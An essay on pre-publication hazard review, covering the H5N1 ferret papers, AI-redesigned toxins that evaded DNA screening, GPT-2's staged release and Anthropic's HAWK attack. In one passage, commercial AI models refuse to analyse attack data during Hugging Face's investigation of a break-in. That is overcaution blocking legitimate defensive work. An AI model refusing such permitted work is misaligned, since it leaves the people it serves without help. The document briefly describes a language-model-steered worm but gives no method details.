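# Peer review as a check on hazardous AI research

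## What peer review checks and where a check for danger could sit

In peer review, independent specialists assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. In the 17th and 18th centuries, editors of medical journals judged submissions almost alone. *Beyond Detection* (Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) says that editors in the 19th century began to acknowledge the limits of their own knowledge and turned to people who knew the subject better. Reviewers advise on whether the work is sound and, at most venues, whether it is worth publishing.

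Some scientifically sound research can help people do serious harm. Biologists argued over this problem with the bird-flu papers of 2011, and AI researchers faced it in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. A hazard review is any assessment, before publication, of whether a result could be used to cause serious harm. Authors, their employers, the servers that host papers, journals and governments can all carry one out. Peer review seems a natural place for one because experts are already reading the paper closely, but how well it would work there depends on what those experts see, what they know and how late the paper reaches them.

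### How a paper gets accepted

A journal editor reads each submission first and can reject it without consulting anyone else. Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, once reported that Nature rejects roughly 75% of submissions this way. For the rest, the editor picks reviewers, reads their advice, then decides whether to publish. Journals use different criteria. PLOS ONE publishes a paper if the reporting is clear, the science is sound and the data support the conclusions, regardless of the work's importance. The process is also confidential. Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, explains in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* that it will not confirm that it has received a given paper, so outsiders cannot reliably count the papers its journals have rejected as too dangerous.

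Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review all papers on one timetable. At NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest, reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers assign papers partly on those bids. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, checks the assignments. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Reviewers get nine pages of main text, plus supplementary material that they may ignore. The NeurIPS (2026) calendar gave them from 29 May to 25 June. They score the paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give an overall mark from 1 to 6. The area chair weighs the reviews and the authors' reply and makes a decision with a more senior chair. In NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the organisers told area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program".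 The review form also has boxes for ethical concerns, including safety and security. Ticking one can bring in ethics reviewers, who can comment on the paper but cannot reject it.

### Correct is one question, dangerous is another

None of the four scores measures danger, and one of them, clarity, can favour papers that are easier to misuse. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines describe a superbly written paper as one that gives an expert reader enough information to reproduce its results. Someone who means harm can use the same information. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) recount in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* that in 2001 al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications, and copied methods from peer-reviewed articles, though the planned attack never happened. Nothing in the account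 suggests that those articles were poorly reviewed.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Peer review ought to reject botched papers, which may be harmless, but it can pass a correct paper that creates such a hazard. Dual-use research of concern is life-science research done for good ends whose results someone could directly misapply to do serious harm. People in AI use "dual-use" more loosely, for anything with both good and harmful applications.

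The two questions also call for different knowledge. A specialist in training methods can judge whether an experiment is sound without knowing what a criminal group can already do or how fast a software company could respond. The rules can conflict too. NeurIPS asks authors for enough information to reproduce their results, but it also asks them to release models at high risk of misuse with safeguards that control their use. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) faced this conflict in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a self-spreading program steered by a language model and tested it on a sealed network. They left the design of its reasoning and its tools out of the public paper, so readers can follow the argument but cannot rerun the experiment from the text.

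### One result, from idea to print

Suppose a university team wants to train a small language model to find unknown flaws in the software that runs water plants. The first chance for a hazard review comes before the team writes any code, when it can still choose a safer design. Atanda and colleagues at the research organisation RAND drew up a biosecurity procedure that such a team could borrow. The lead researcher submits a short form with the proposal, which takes under half an hour to fill in, and a longer form within eight weeks of the start and no later than the midpoint. The team repeats both forms at the end, because some hazards appear only once the work is under way. Managers work with an independent review body to place the project on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and consequence. The outcome can range from continuing the project, to limiting publication of its methods or data,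 to halting it.

The next place for a check is the funder. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British public funder, sets out its rules in its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last updated in June 2026. Applicants must identify possible misuse, and grant reviewers must consider whether the work is justified and whether the application gives an adequate account of alternatives. UKRI can attach conditions to its funding. The statement covers AI where it overlaps with biology, so it would apply to a project on protein design but not to the water-plant project. A funder has real leverage over a project, but it has to guess what the results will be.

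Once the model works, the employer can look at an actual result. Guan and colleagues took their result through several offices of their university and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat before they released the paper. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a more formal process, in which a committee of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert in the field all sign a public log of what they decided to restrict. The log is useful because a team that may withhold whatever it calls hazardous could also use that permission to hide embarrassing results.

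Authors left to themselves address the risks of their work unevenly. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. Authors recognised in 57% of the papers that the work could help both attackers and defenders, but they reported a concrete countermeasure in only 15%, or 33% if general advice on defence counts. Some may have withheld code for safety without saying so, which would make the true gap smaller.

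Then the team posts a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review. The server's staff may screen it briefly. NeurIPS allows preprints, and Guan and colleagues posted theirs while academic reviewers were still reading it. Preprints are the weak point of peer review as a safeguard, because when a reviewer flags the water-plant paper in June, it may have been available for anyone to download since May.

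Submission is a real checkpoint if the team has not already released the work. PLOS lists dual-use research of concern among the problems for which its editors should pause and contact the journal office. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, lets a journal commission a separate peer review of the misuse risk alone, by people suited to judge it. At FAccT, a computing conference on fairness and accountability, reviewers tick a box to flag a concern, and the programme chairs then study the paper and may add reviewers who know the area. After publication, Springer can still correct, retract or remove a paper, but it cannot recall the copies. A refusal also does not bind anyone else. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* describes a meeting of publishers and editors at which the participants discussed alternative publication routes as a vulnerability.

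### The choices between yes and no

A hazard review can end in several ways, and most of them let the science out in some form.

| Decision | What happens | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone gets the paper, data and code at once | Nobody can take it back |
| Delay | Authors wait, usually so that someone can prepare a remedy | The remedy may not arrive in time |
| Redaction | Authors publish the paper without its sensitive details | Outsiders cannot fully check the result, and a skilled reader may fill the gap |
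| Staged release | A developer releases a model in steps, usually weaker versions first, and looks for harm in between | Harm may take longer to appear than the interval allows |
| Tiered access | Authors publish the findings and give sensitive data or code only to vetted applicants | Someone has to run the vetting, possibly for years |
| Refusal | A journal, conference or employer declines to publish | The authors may go elsewhere |

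Redaction can be combined with vetted access. Guan and colleagues redacted their paper and are also working with their university on vetted access to the code. Delay is routine in software security, where whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainer a fixed period before the details become public. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, say this period is commonly 90 days. Springer expects the risks of a paper that is otherwise fit to publish to outweigh its benefits only very rarely.

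### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

To choose among these options, a reviewer needs a way to tell who gains. The usual starting point is Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They ask only whether disclosing a piece of research will, on balance, increase or reduce deliberate misuse. They leave out accidents and the ordinary benefits of open science, so finding that disclosure would increase misuse is not enough by itself to show that a paper should stay unpublished.

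On the attackers' side, the first question is whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If so, publication changes little. Researchers often add that another group will publish the same thing next month. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that argument, rightly, I think, because everyone in the field could make it at once. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they want the whole field to adopt.

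The other question is whether attackers can use what they read. That depends on whether they notice and understand the paper, and whether it contains everything they need or they would still have to find money, equipment and know-how. Attackers can also use knowledge meant for defence, as when the design of a detector shows how to evade it. The people to worry about are therefore those capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts with what is released. Code helps less skilled people, while trained model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) help those who could not afford the training.

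How much disclosure helps defenders also depends on what they already know and whether they can use the information. A warning is worth little if the danger was already obvious. Disclosure helps only if more people then work on a remedy, a remedy exists, and the remedy can be widely adopted without too much expense or effort. A company can change its own website overnight, but changing the habits of millions of people is much harder.

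After a software flaw is published, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and automatic updates carry it to users. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems that let the holder of one ordinary key work out the key to the whole building, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Some viruses have no vaccine. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch cannot fix this because the fraud relies on people recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse will often look more like the telephone fraud than the software flaw, and they tentatively conclude that publication will harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

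The framework does not weight its factors, so two careful people can apply it and reach different conclusions. It is also awkward to use in peer review, where reviewers see only one manuscript. Shevlane and Dafoe advise judging the line of research a paper belongs to, since later work may remove the flaw that makes today's method harmless.

### The case for openness, and what has happened to it

Defenders of open publication have a strong argument that secrecy mostly restricts honest people with few resources, because capable attackers can steal, buy or rebuild what researchers withhold. Many of the people who would find a remedy are among those restricted, so hidden flaws stay unfixed. Restriction also concentrates power in whoever holds the secret and makes it harder for outsiders to check what laboratories are doing. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people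 get their material cited by AI search engines, applies this argument to its own findings. It argues that its measurements will help defenders more than manipulators, because firms already sell help with getting cited. The researchers still withheld the templates for generating such content.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models part of this mathematically. Commey assumes that a group denied access to a withheld model finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the probability that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model now therefore raises the group's expected capability at that date by q × e^(−λt), where q is the model's usefulness to the group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders at large, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If q is the same for both, then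 one year later release has added 0.39q for the attackers and 0.50q for the defenders, who gain more because they would have waited longer for a substitute.

That is the strongest form of the argument for openness, but the same formula also supports the opposite case, because an opportunist with no other route has a λ near zero and gains almost the whole of q. Commey also counts irreversible losses, and finds that each of four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions. Nobody has yet measured the rates, but one incident in July 2026 favours openness. When the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in, commercial models refused to analyse the attack data, and its staff finished the job with an openly available model on their own machines.

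The comparison with software has also become less reassuring, because disclosure now seems riskier even there. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, while the time from report to fix did not noticeably change. They also found that half a year after a fix for client software comes out, more than a tenth of a company's machines may still lack it. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that, among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from disclosure to first exploit fell from 771 days for 2018 to zero for 2025–2026. I would not rely heavily on that figure, since recent flaws have had no time to be exploited late, and Lbath and colleagues saw no noticeable recent change in the time to attack.

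The main alternative to publishing for everyone or no one is to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and the share that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%. The number exploited did not change, so the result is better evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers than that attacks declined. Independent researchers, who also had no access, moved their searches to other companies' code.

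A head start of this kind helps only if the chosen defenders deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the general release. The Glasswing firms could repair their own products. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cautions that the balance may not favour openness at all for some biological risks. With such risks, early access is also much less useful to defenders who have no remedy to deploy.

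## Journals: the bird-flu papers of 2011 and the AI-redesigned toxins of 2025

Life-science journals began screening papers for danger well before anyone in AI did. In 2001 Australian researchers published an account of a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and later that year someone mailed anthrax spores to members of the US Congress and the media. On 15 February 2003 a group of 32 editors, most of them American, released a joint statement in Denver, as Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research*. They agreed that editors should modify or reject a paper they judge too harmful to print as it stands. They also promised to keep publishing enough detail for other scientists to repeat the experiments. These promises conflict when the details needed to repeat an experiment are also what make the paper dangerous. According to the National Academies'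 *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), there was still no agreed rule for choosing between them fourteen years later.

### What the screening caught

Journals' biosecurity screening flagged very few manuscripts, according to figures Rappert (2014) collected in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* The American Society for Microbiology's journals gave 3 manuscripts in a sample of 16,000 an extra biosecurity review. The Nature group flagged 28 of its 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none of them for that reason.

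The security scholar Harris (2016) told a National Academies committee that, in a survey published in 2012, only 11 of 127 journal editors reported a written policy on dual-use research of concern. Nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) gives the first figure as 7.7% of 155 replies. Nearly three-quarters of the editors still agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term, and another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant running two kinds of peer review.

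Editors who wanted an outside opinion could ask the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the US government set up in 2005. The board reviewed only six manuscripts in its first decade, and journals eventually published all six.

| Manuscripts and date received | The board's advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two papers on the 1918 influenza virus, September 2005 | Publish, and say more about the public-health benefits | Science and Nature published them |
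| Smallpox virus genomes, November 2005 | Publish, with context on safety and benefits | Science published it |
| An experimental anthrax vaccine, November 2011 | Repair the scientific weaknesses, which would probably remove the concern | The journal Vaccine published it |
| Two papers on H5N1 bird flu, November 2011 | Redact both; in March 2012, publish revised versions | Nature and Science published them |

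Even the mild advice did not always stick. Science printed its 1918 paper without the changes of wording that the board had recommended.

Harris knew of only two papers that editors had rejected because they could not agree with the authors on what to cut. One described how the smallpox virus could be made to escape diagnostic tests, and the other modelled anthrax attacks. The smallpox paper appeared elsewhere.

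Even if each journal would usually refuse a dangerous paper, an author who tries several will probably often find one that accepts it. If five journals each had an independent 80% chance of refusing a dangerous but scientifically sound paper, and the author was willing to try them all, all five would refuse it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The paper would therefore be published about two times in three. For all five to refuse it nine times in ten, each would need about a 98% chance of refusing. These figures are only illustrative, and real journals do not decide independently. If all five followed the same expert advice, the chance that all refuse would rise back towards 80%, so the calculation supports shared advice more than stricter editors.

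Low counts could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that editors miss them. The National Academies committee could not tell which, because nobody collects figures across journals on papers refused or changed. Closer screening outside journals did flag more. Holtcamp describes one group that screened 3,444 progress summaries sent to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and flagged 2.9% as having dual-use potential. Another group flagged 1.6% of 734 project registrations, about a dozen, and on closer reading found none whose results could readily cause public harm. That suggests dangerous work is rare, but the sample is small and comes from one biosafety committee. Scientists may also be poor judges of their own work. British researchers held seminars with some 3,000 scientists between 2004 and 2008 and found that very few had thought about how others might misuse their work.

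### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*. The editors recognised that someone could use the results to make a weapon, gave the papers special review and sought the opinion of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

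The board's members, who held security clearances, read the manuscripts and spoke to both lead authors. All 23 voted to recommend that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the mutations and the experimental details that would let someone repeat the work. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority over publication. The journals and the researchers agreed anyway, but *Science* did so on the condition that the US government produce a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

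In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on this kind of experiment, which eventually lasted a year. In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. In March, the board reviewed revised manuscripts and more information about how the altered viruses spread. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's.

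The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, about six months after the board's first review, and Science published Fouchier's later that year.

### The argument over redaction

The case for redaction was that an attacker would have needed to make only a few changes to the virus's proteins. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), who had both sat on the board, recall in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* the fear that anyone with basic laboratory skills could use the list of changes. The board's members thought that the likely benefits, such as better vaccines or earlier warning from bird populations, did not justify that risk. They also worried about accidents, because the virus could escape from any laboratory that repeated the experiment. Some critics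 went further, such as the microbiologist Richard Ebright, who thought that nobody should have done the experiments.

Supporters of publication answered that health agencies needed the dangerous details to know which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. They also had a diplomatic argument. In 2011, after years of dispute, countries had agreed to share samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential. Harris reports that both the NSABB and the WHO worried that this agreement would suffer if the countries supplying samples could not see the results.

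Neither benefit strictly required publishing the details to everyone. A trusted office could have sent them to health agencies and flu laboratories around the world, and much of the dispute was about whether such an office could exist. The board changed its mind partly because its members had come to think the viruses less dangerous than they first seemed, but also because there was no such office. One member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work", because no good international channel existed for passing on the details and no agency would take the job. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the board's first judgement of the danger was wrong. A third of those voting still opposed full publication of Fouchier's paper.

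### Why American policy left so little in between

NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, lets scientists publish fundamental research freely unless the government classifies it. Imperiale and Casadevall say this leaves a choice between open publication and secrecy, with no option in between. Classification would not have worked for the flu papers, because the teams had done the research in unclassified laboratories and the US had no power to classify foreign research.

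Export controls also complicated redaction. American rules require a licence before anyone shares certain information about dangerous pathogens with foreigners. They exempt fundamental research if researchers publish it and share it broadly. Once an author cuts the sensitive part of a paper, that part may lose the exemption, and sending it to a colleague abroad, or even to a foreign colleague in the same building, may require a licence. Harris did not think this ruled out redaction. A licence application at least gives officials an orderly, legal way to decide who may see the details, and the Dutch had just shown that it could be done.

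Authors could still redact voluntarily. In 2013 researchers in California reported a new botulinum toxin that the available antitoxins did not seem to stop, and the Journal of Infectious Diseases published their work without the genetic sequence. Later tests showed that existing antitoxins did work. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what the editors knew, but it kept other laboratories from checking the claim about antitoxins. If the toxin had been resistant, the omission would also have slowed work on a remedy.

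US officials responded to the flu papers mainly by requiring earlier review. From March 2012, government agencies had to review proposed and continuing projects that involved any of 15 dangerous agents and might produce any of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. Epstein notes that this policy would have caught both flu studies at the proposal stage. The policy and its successors up to 2024 applied only to government-funded research. Journals got no equivalent, and in 2018 Imperiale and Casadevall were still asking for a national board that editors could consult about publication.

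### How Science handled the redesigned toxins

The next important test was *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), which found that AI-redesigned toxin sequences could get past the software companies use to screen DNA orders. The companies' screening was then improved.

Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft wrote the first internal report in October 2023 and showed it to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. Jacob Beal, who worked on the fix, explains in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* that the team also told people who already had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within hours, since keeping it secret from them would have gained nothing. The group worked in confidence for ten months. Around July 2024, it told DNA companies worldwide about the weakness and the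 fix through a trade consortium that now has more than 40 members in ten countries.

The public learned of the work only in December 2024, through Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, which left out much of the detail. The team had consulted outside experts, who disagreed about how much to release. Some wanted everything public so that other people could build on it, while others wanted restraint. The manuscript submitted to *Science* also left out sensitive material and explained why. Horvitz said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the peer reviewers asked for some of that material anyway.

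The team's answer was tiered access. For each item they asked what a malicious reader could do with it, and how much easier public release would make that compared with using the tools already on the internet. Much of what the preprint had omitted passed this test and went into the published paper. They sorted the rest into three restricted tiers:

- the redesigned sequences;
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening had caught;
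- the software.

IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, holds the material. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that most researchers with a recognisable institution and a reason should be given access, and that anyone turned down receives the reasons and can contest them. The rules also provide for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that, to the company's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

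Science published the paper on 2 October 2025. Wittmann said on the podcast that the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two, and that he and Horvitz wrote the first paper within a month. But the team then spent "a year and a half to nearly two years" working out what to publish and how.

### What the review added, and whether others can repeat it

Peer review did not find this hazard, because the authors already knew about it from the start. The most important protective step, warning the companies before the public, was complete before the preprint appeared. The reviewers pushed for disclosure, as one would expect, since their job is to check results. This did some good because it made the authors find a way for outsiders to test the work. Without that pressure, the less detailed preprint might have remained the main public record, with no settled way for other laboratories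 to get the missing details.

In 2011 Science said it would redact Fouchier's paper only if there was a plan for sharing the omitted details. In March 2012 the NSABB urged the US government to quickly create a mechanism for such sharing. In 2025 a company and a charity set up a very similar mechanism, but only for one paper.

The arrangement suited this case unusually well. The defenders were a fairly small group of companies that already met in one consortium, and they could update their software. So, in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a remedy existed and the people who needed it could adopt it. The authors also had a rich employer and could wait. A doctoral student with a competitor close behind could not easily spend 18 months negotiating over an appendix, or endow a charity. Bird flu had no equivalent of the software update, so a delay would have helped less.

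Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi report in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that a consortium of biosecurity specialists has since taken part in a second coordinated response, to a study of "split toxins". The consortium has drawn up standard data-sharing agreements and is setting up a permanent working group. This should shorten the confidential stage, but it does not settle what a journal prints afterwards. No count of requests, approvals or refusals under the access scheme seems to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee lets legitimate researchers in quickly or has ever turned anyone away. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies involved, wanted someone to repeat the study every six months, because the tools it had tested were already two years old when the paper came out. If each repeat took as long to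 publish as the original, three more would be due before the first repeat appeared.

Journal review also requires authors to cooperate. Their cooperation has mattered more since the use of preprints surged during the COVID-19 pandemic, as Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues noted in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021). Wittmann's team used its preprint to release less than the final paper, but authors who had not noticed the danger would have posted everything.

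### The position in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. *Dual use and gain-of-function research* (Giordano and DiEuliis, 2025) describes a proposed pause on all domestic gain-of-function research, meaning work that gives an organism new properties, while officials revise the existing policy. Giordano and DiEuliis caution that the pause cannot bind other countries and may give rivals an opening. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that executive orders from both Biden and Trump also tied federal research money to buying DNA from suppliers that screen customers' orders. It recommends that the law make screening compulsory, which shows how much still depended on funding conditions.

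These measures apply to research funding, laboratories and suppliers, and do little to help an editor who has a finished manuscript. When publishers and editors met at the WHO in September 2025, two days before Science published the toxin paper, they were still discussing conflicting definitions of dual-use research and researchers' lack of awareness of it. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a more recent American proposal, would have institutions and journals review high-consequence manuscripts before submission. Publishers, funders and security agencies would jointly write the criteria for redaction and delay.

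The bioethicist David Resnik, who helped run the survey of editors published in 2012, wants journals to be open about how they review such papers. He notes that transparency is a central principle of both the 2025 order and a new NIH policy on the committees that oversee laboratory safety. Journals have a fair reason for caution, since announcing that a particular paper was too dangerous to print would tell people what to look for. Publishing annual totals of papers flagged, changed and refused would carry much less of that risk, and would show whether journals still flag as few papers as they did in the 2000s.

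Another proposal would settle access before a paper reaches a journal. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data about pathogens into five levels by how much they would help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. The lowest level, which covers the vast majority of biological data, would stay entirely open. At the higher levels, approved researchers would run their code on a secure computer system that holds the data, and could take out only results that had been checked. They could use the data without receiving a copy, which goes further than the non-disclosure agreements at IBBIS. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies a similar idea to the AI tools themselves, with levels of risk and checks on users.

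There is some evidence that restricting data would work. Two biological models did worse on tasks involving certain viruses when their developers left data on those viruses out of the training. But Bloomfield and colleagues also report that further training on such data improved one of the models again, so the control depends on keeping the data out of reach after a model's release. They would restrict only newly created data and would lift restrictions on pathogens that are causing a serious outbreak. They concede that their levels rest on the untested assumption that detailed laboratory measurements matter more than plain genetic sequences. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If these predictions keep improving, data that are already public may be enough to train such models, and the levels would need to be redrawn.

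## Laboratories: GPT-2 in 2019 and the results withheld in 2026

An AI company can publish a result without a journal or conference by posting the paper and model on its own website, so any hazard review happens inside the company and under its own rules. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early test of this arrangement, and people argued about it fiercely.

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of text for several coherent paragraphs. In February 2019, OpenAI announced four sizes of the model but released only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's own account of the episode, explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and mass-produce abusive social media posts. OpenAI wanted time to study the risks and for the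 public to become warier of what it read.

| 2019 | Model released | Released with it | Models still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and a blog post | The three larger ones |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training text and a simple detector | 774 million and 1.5 billion |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts | 1.5 billion |
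| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report | None |

### What OpenAI learned between releases

OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who understood little about machine learning, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. This talk had declined by mid-May. Such monitoring works for amateurs and spammers who discuss their plans in public. It would probably miss a state agency, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

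OpenAI gave four academic partners early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the output, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the models, the University of Oregon studied the models' biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors worked after someone had retrained the model. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. OpenAI therefore reviewed the partners' papers for hazards before any journal received them, although it was also the company whose model they were testing.

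The Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason for releasing the full model. Some readers noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The Middlebury team retrained GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist movements and got consistent propaganda for each, which showed that misuse was possible even though nobody had seen it happen.

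Detection got harder as the models grew. On text generated with no limits on word choice, OpenAI's simple detector was 88% accurate for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. The November detector reached about 95%, but even that accuracy produces mostly false alarms when machine-written text is rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it catches 95 of the fakes but also flags 495 genuine posts, so about five out of six accusations are wrong. OpenAI did not think the detector was accurate enough to use alone, and acknowledged that publishing it could help people evade it.

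Meanwhile, others were building similar models. In August, students at Brown University published a replication of GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues also mention comparable models from Salesforce, Facebook, AI21, and the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington. By a loose count, that makes six other groups by November. There may have been more, because OpenAI could find out little about unpublished attempts.

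### Was the delay worth it?

Many prominent researchers criticised the decision. Zachary Lipton, for example, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Critics also objected that outsiders could not check claims about a model they could not run. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced the quarrel to three underlying disagreements:

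- Some people worried most about misuse, others about a few rich laboratories gaining control of the technology.
- Some thought a delay would give defenders time to prepare, while others expected another group to release the same thing anyway.
- Some expected much more dangerous systems soon, which would make it worth practising on a mild case. Others thought such systems were far off.

On the first point, the critics were mostly right about GPT-2 itself. The model's abilities are now trivial, and OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But that report is weak evidence about what an immediate full release would have done, because the strongest version had been unavailable until then.

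The charge that the delay was futile is partly right, since the Brown students needed about six months and the delay did little to stop a capable group. It could still hold back people without the skill or computing power to train a model, and Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to affect mainly attackers of low and moderate ability. They also accepted that secrecy no longer worked as a strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller version.

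The complaint about verification was fair in February but much weaker by the end of the year, because anyone could study samples from the full model from May and run it from November. Nobody can settle whether OpenAI was motivated by publicity, but its own monitoring gives the critics some support. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the online talk about misuse to the media attention that followed the February announcement. OpenAI's public warning had also introduced the idea of misuse to people who might try it.

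The best defence of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is that it was practice for later releases. Other groups had released larger models by November, so withholding the last version no longer protected much, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give later developers an example of a complete staged release. It also worked on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together. OpenAI learned that negotiating with each partner separately was slow and that every additional partner made a leak more likely. Leaks turned out to be a real weakness of staged release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022, before releasing the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion, Stability AI offered the model as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

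OpenAI had also chosen its own examiners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it for reporting unflattering findings.

### An attack that anyone could check

By 2026 the laboratories had more serious results to withhold than fluent text. On 28 July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for signatures that would resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize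 in that kind of cryptography. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, consulted academics and gave advance copies to the US government and industry. It then published the full method, with code that demonstrates the attack. The company itself decided to publish, but anyone could check the result. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that verifying an attack like this is extremely easy, because others can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys.

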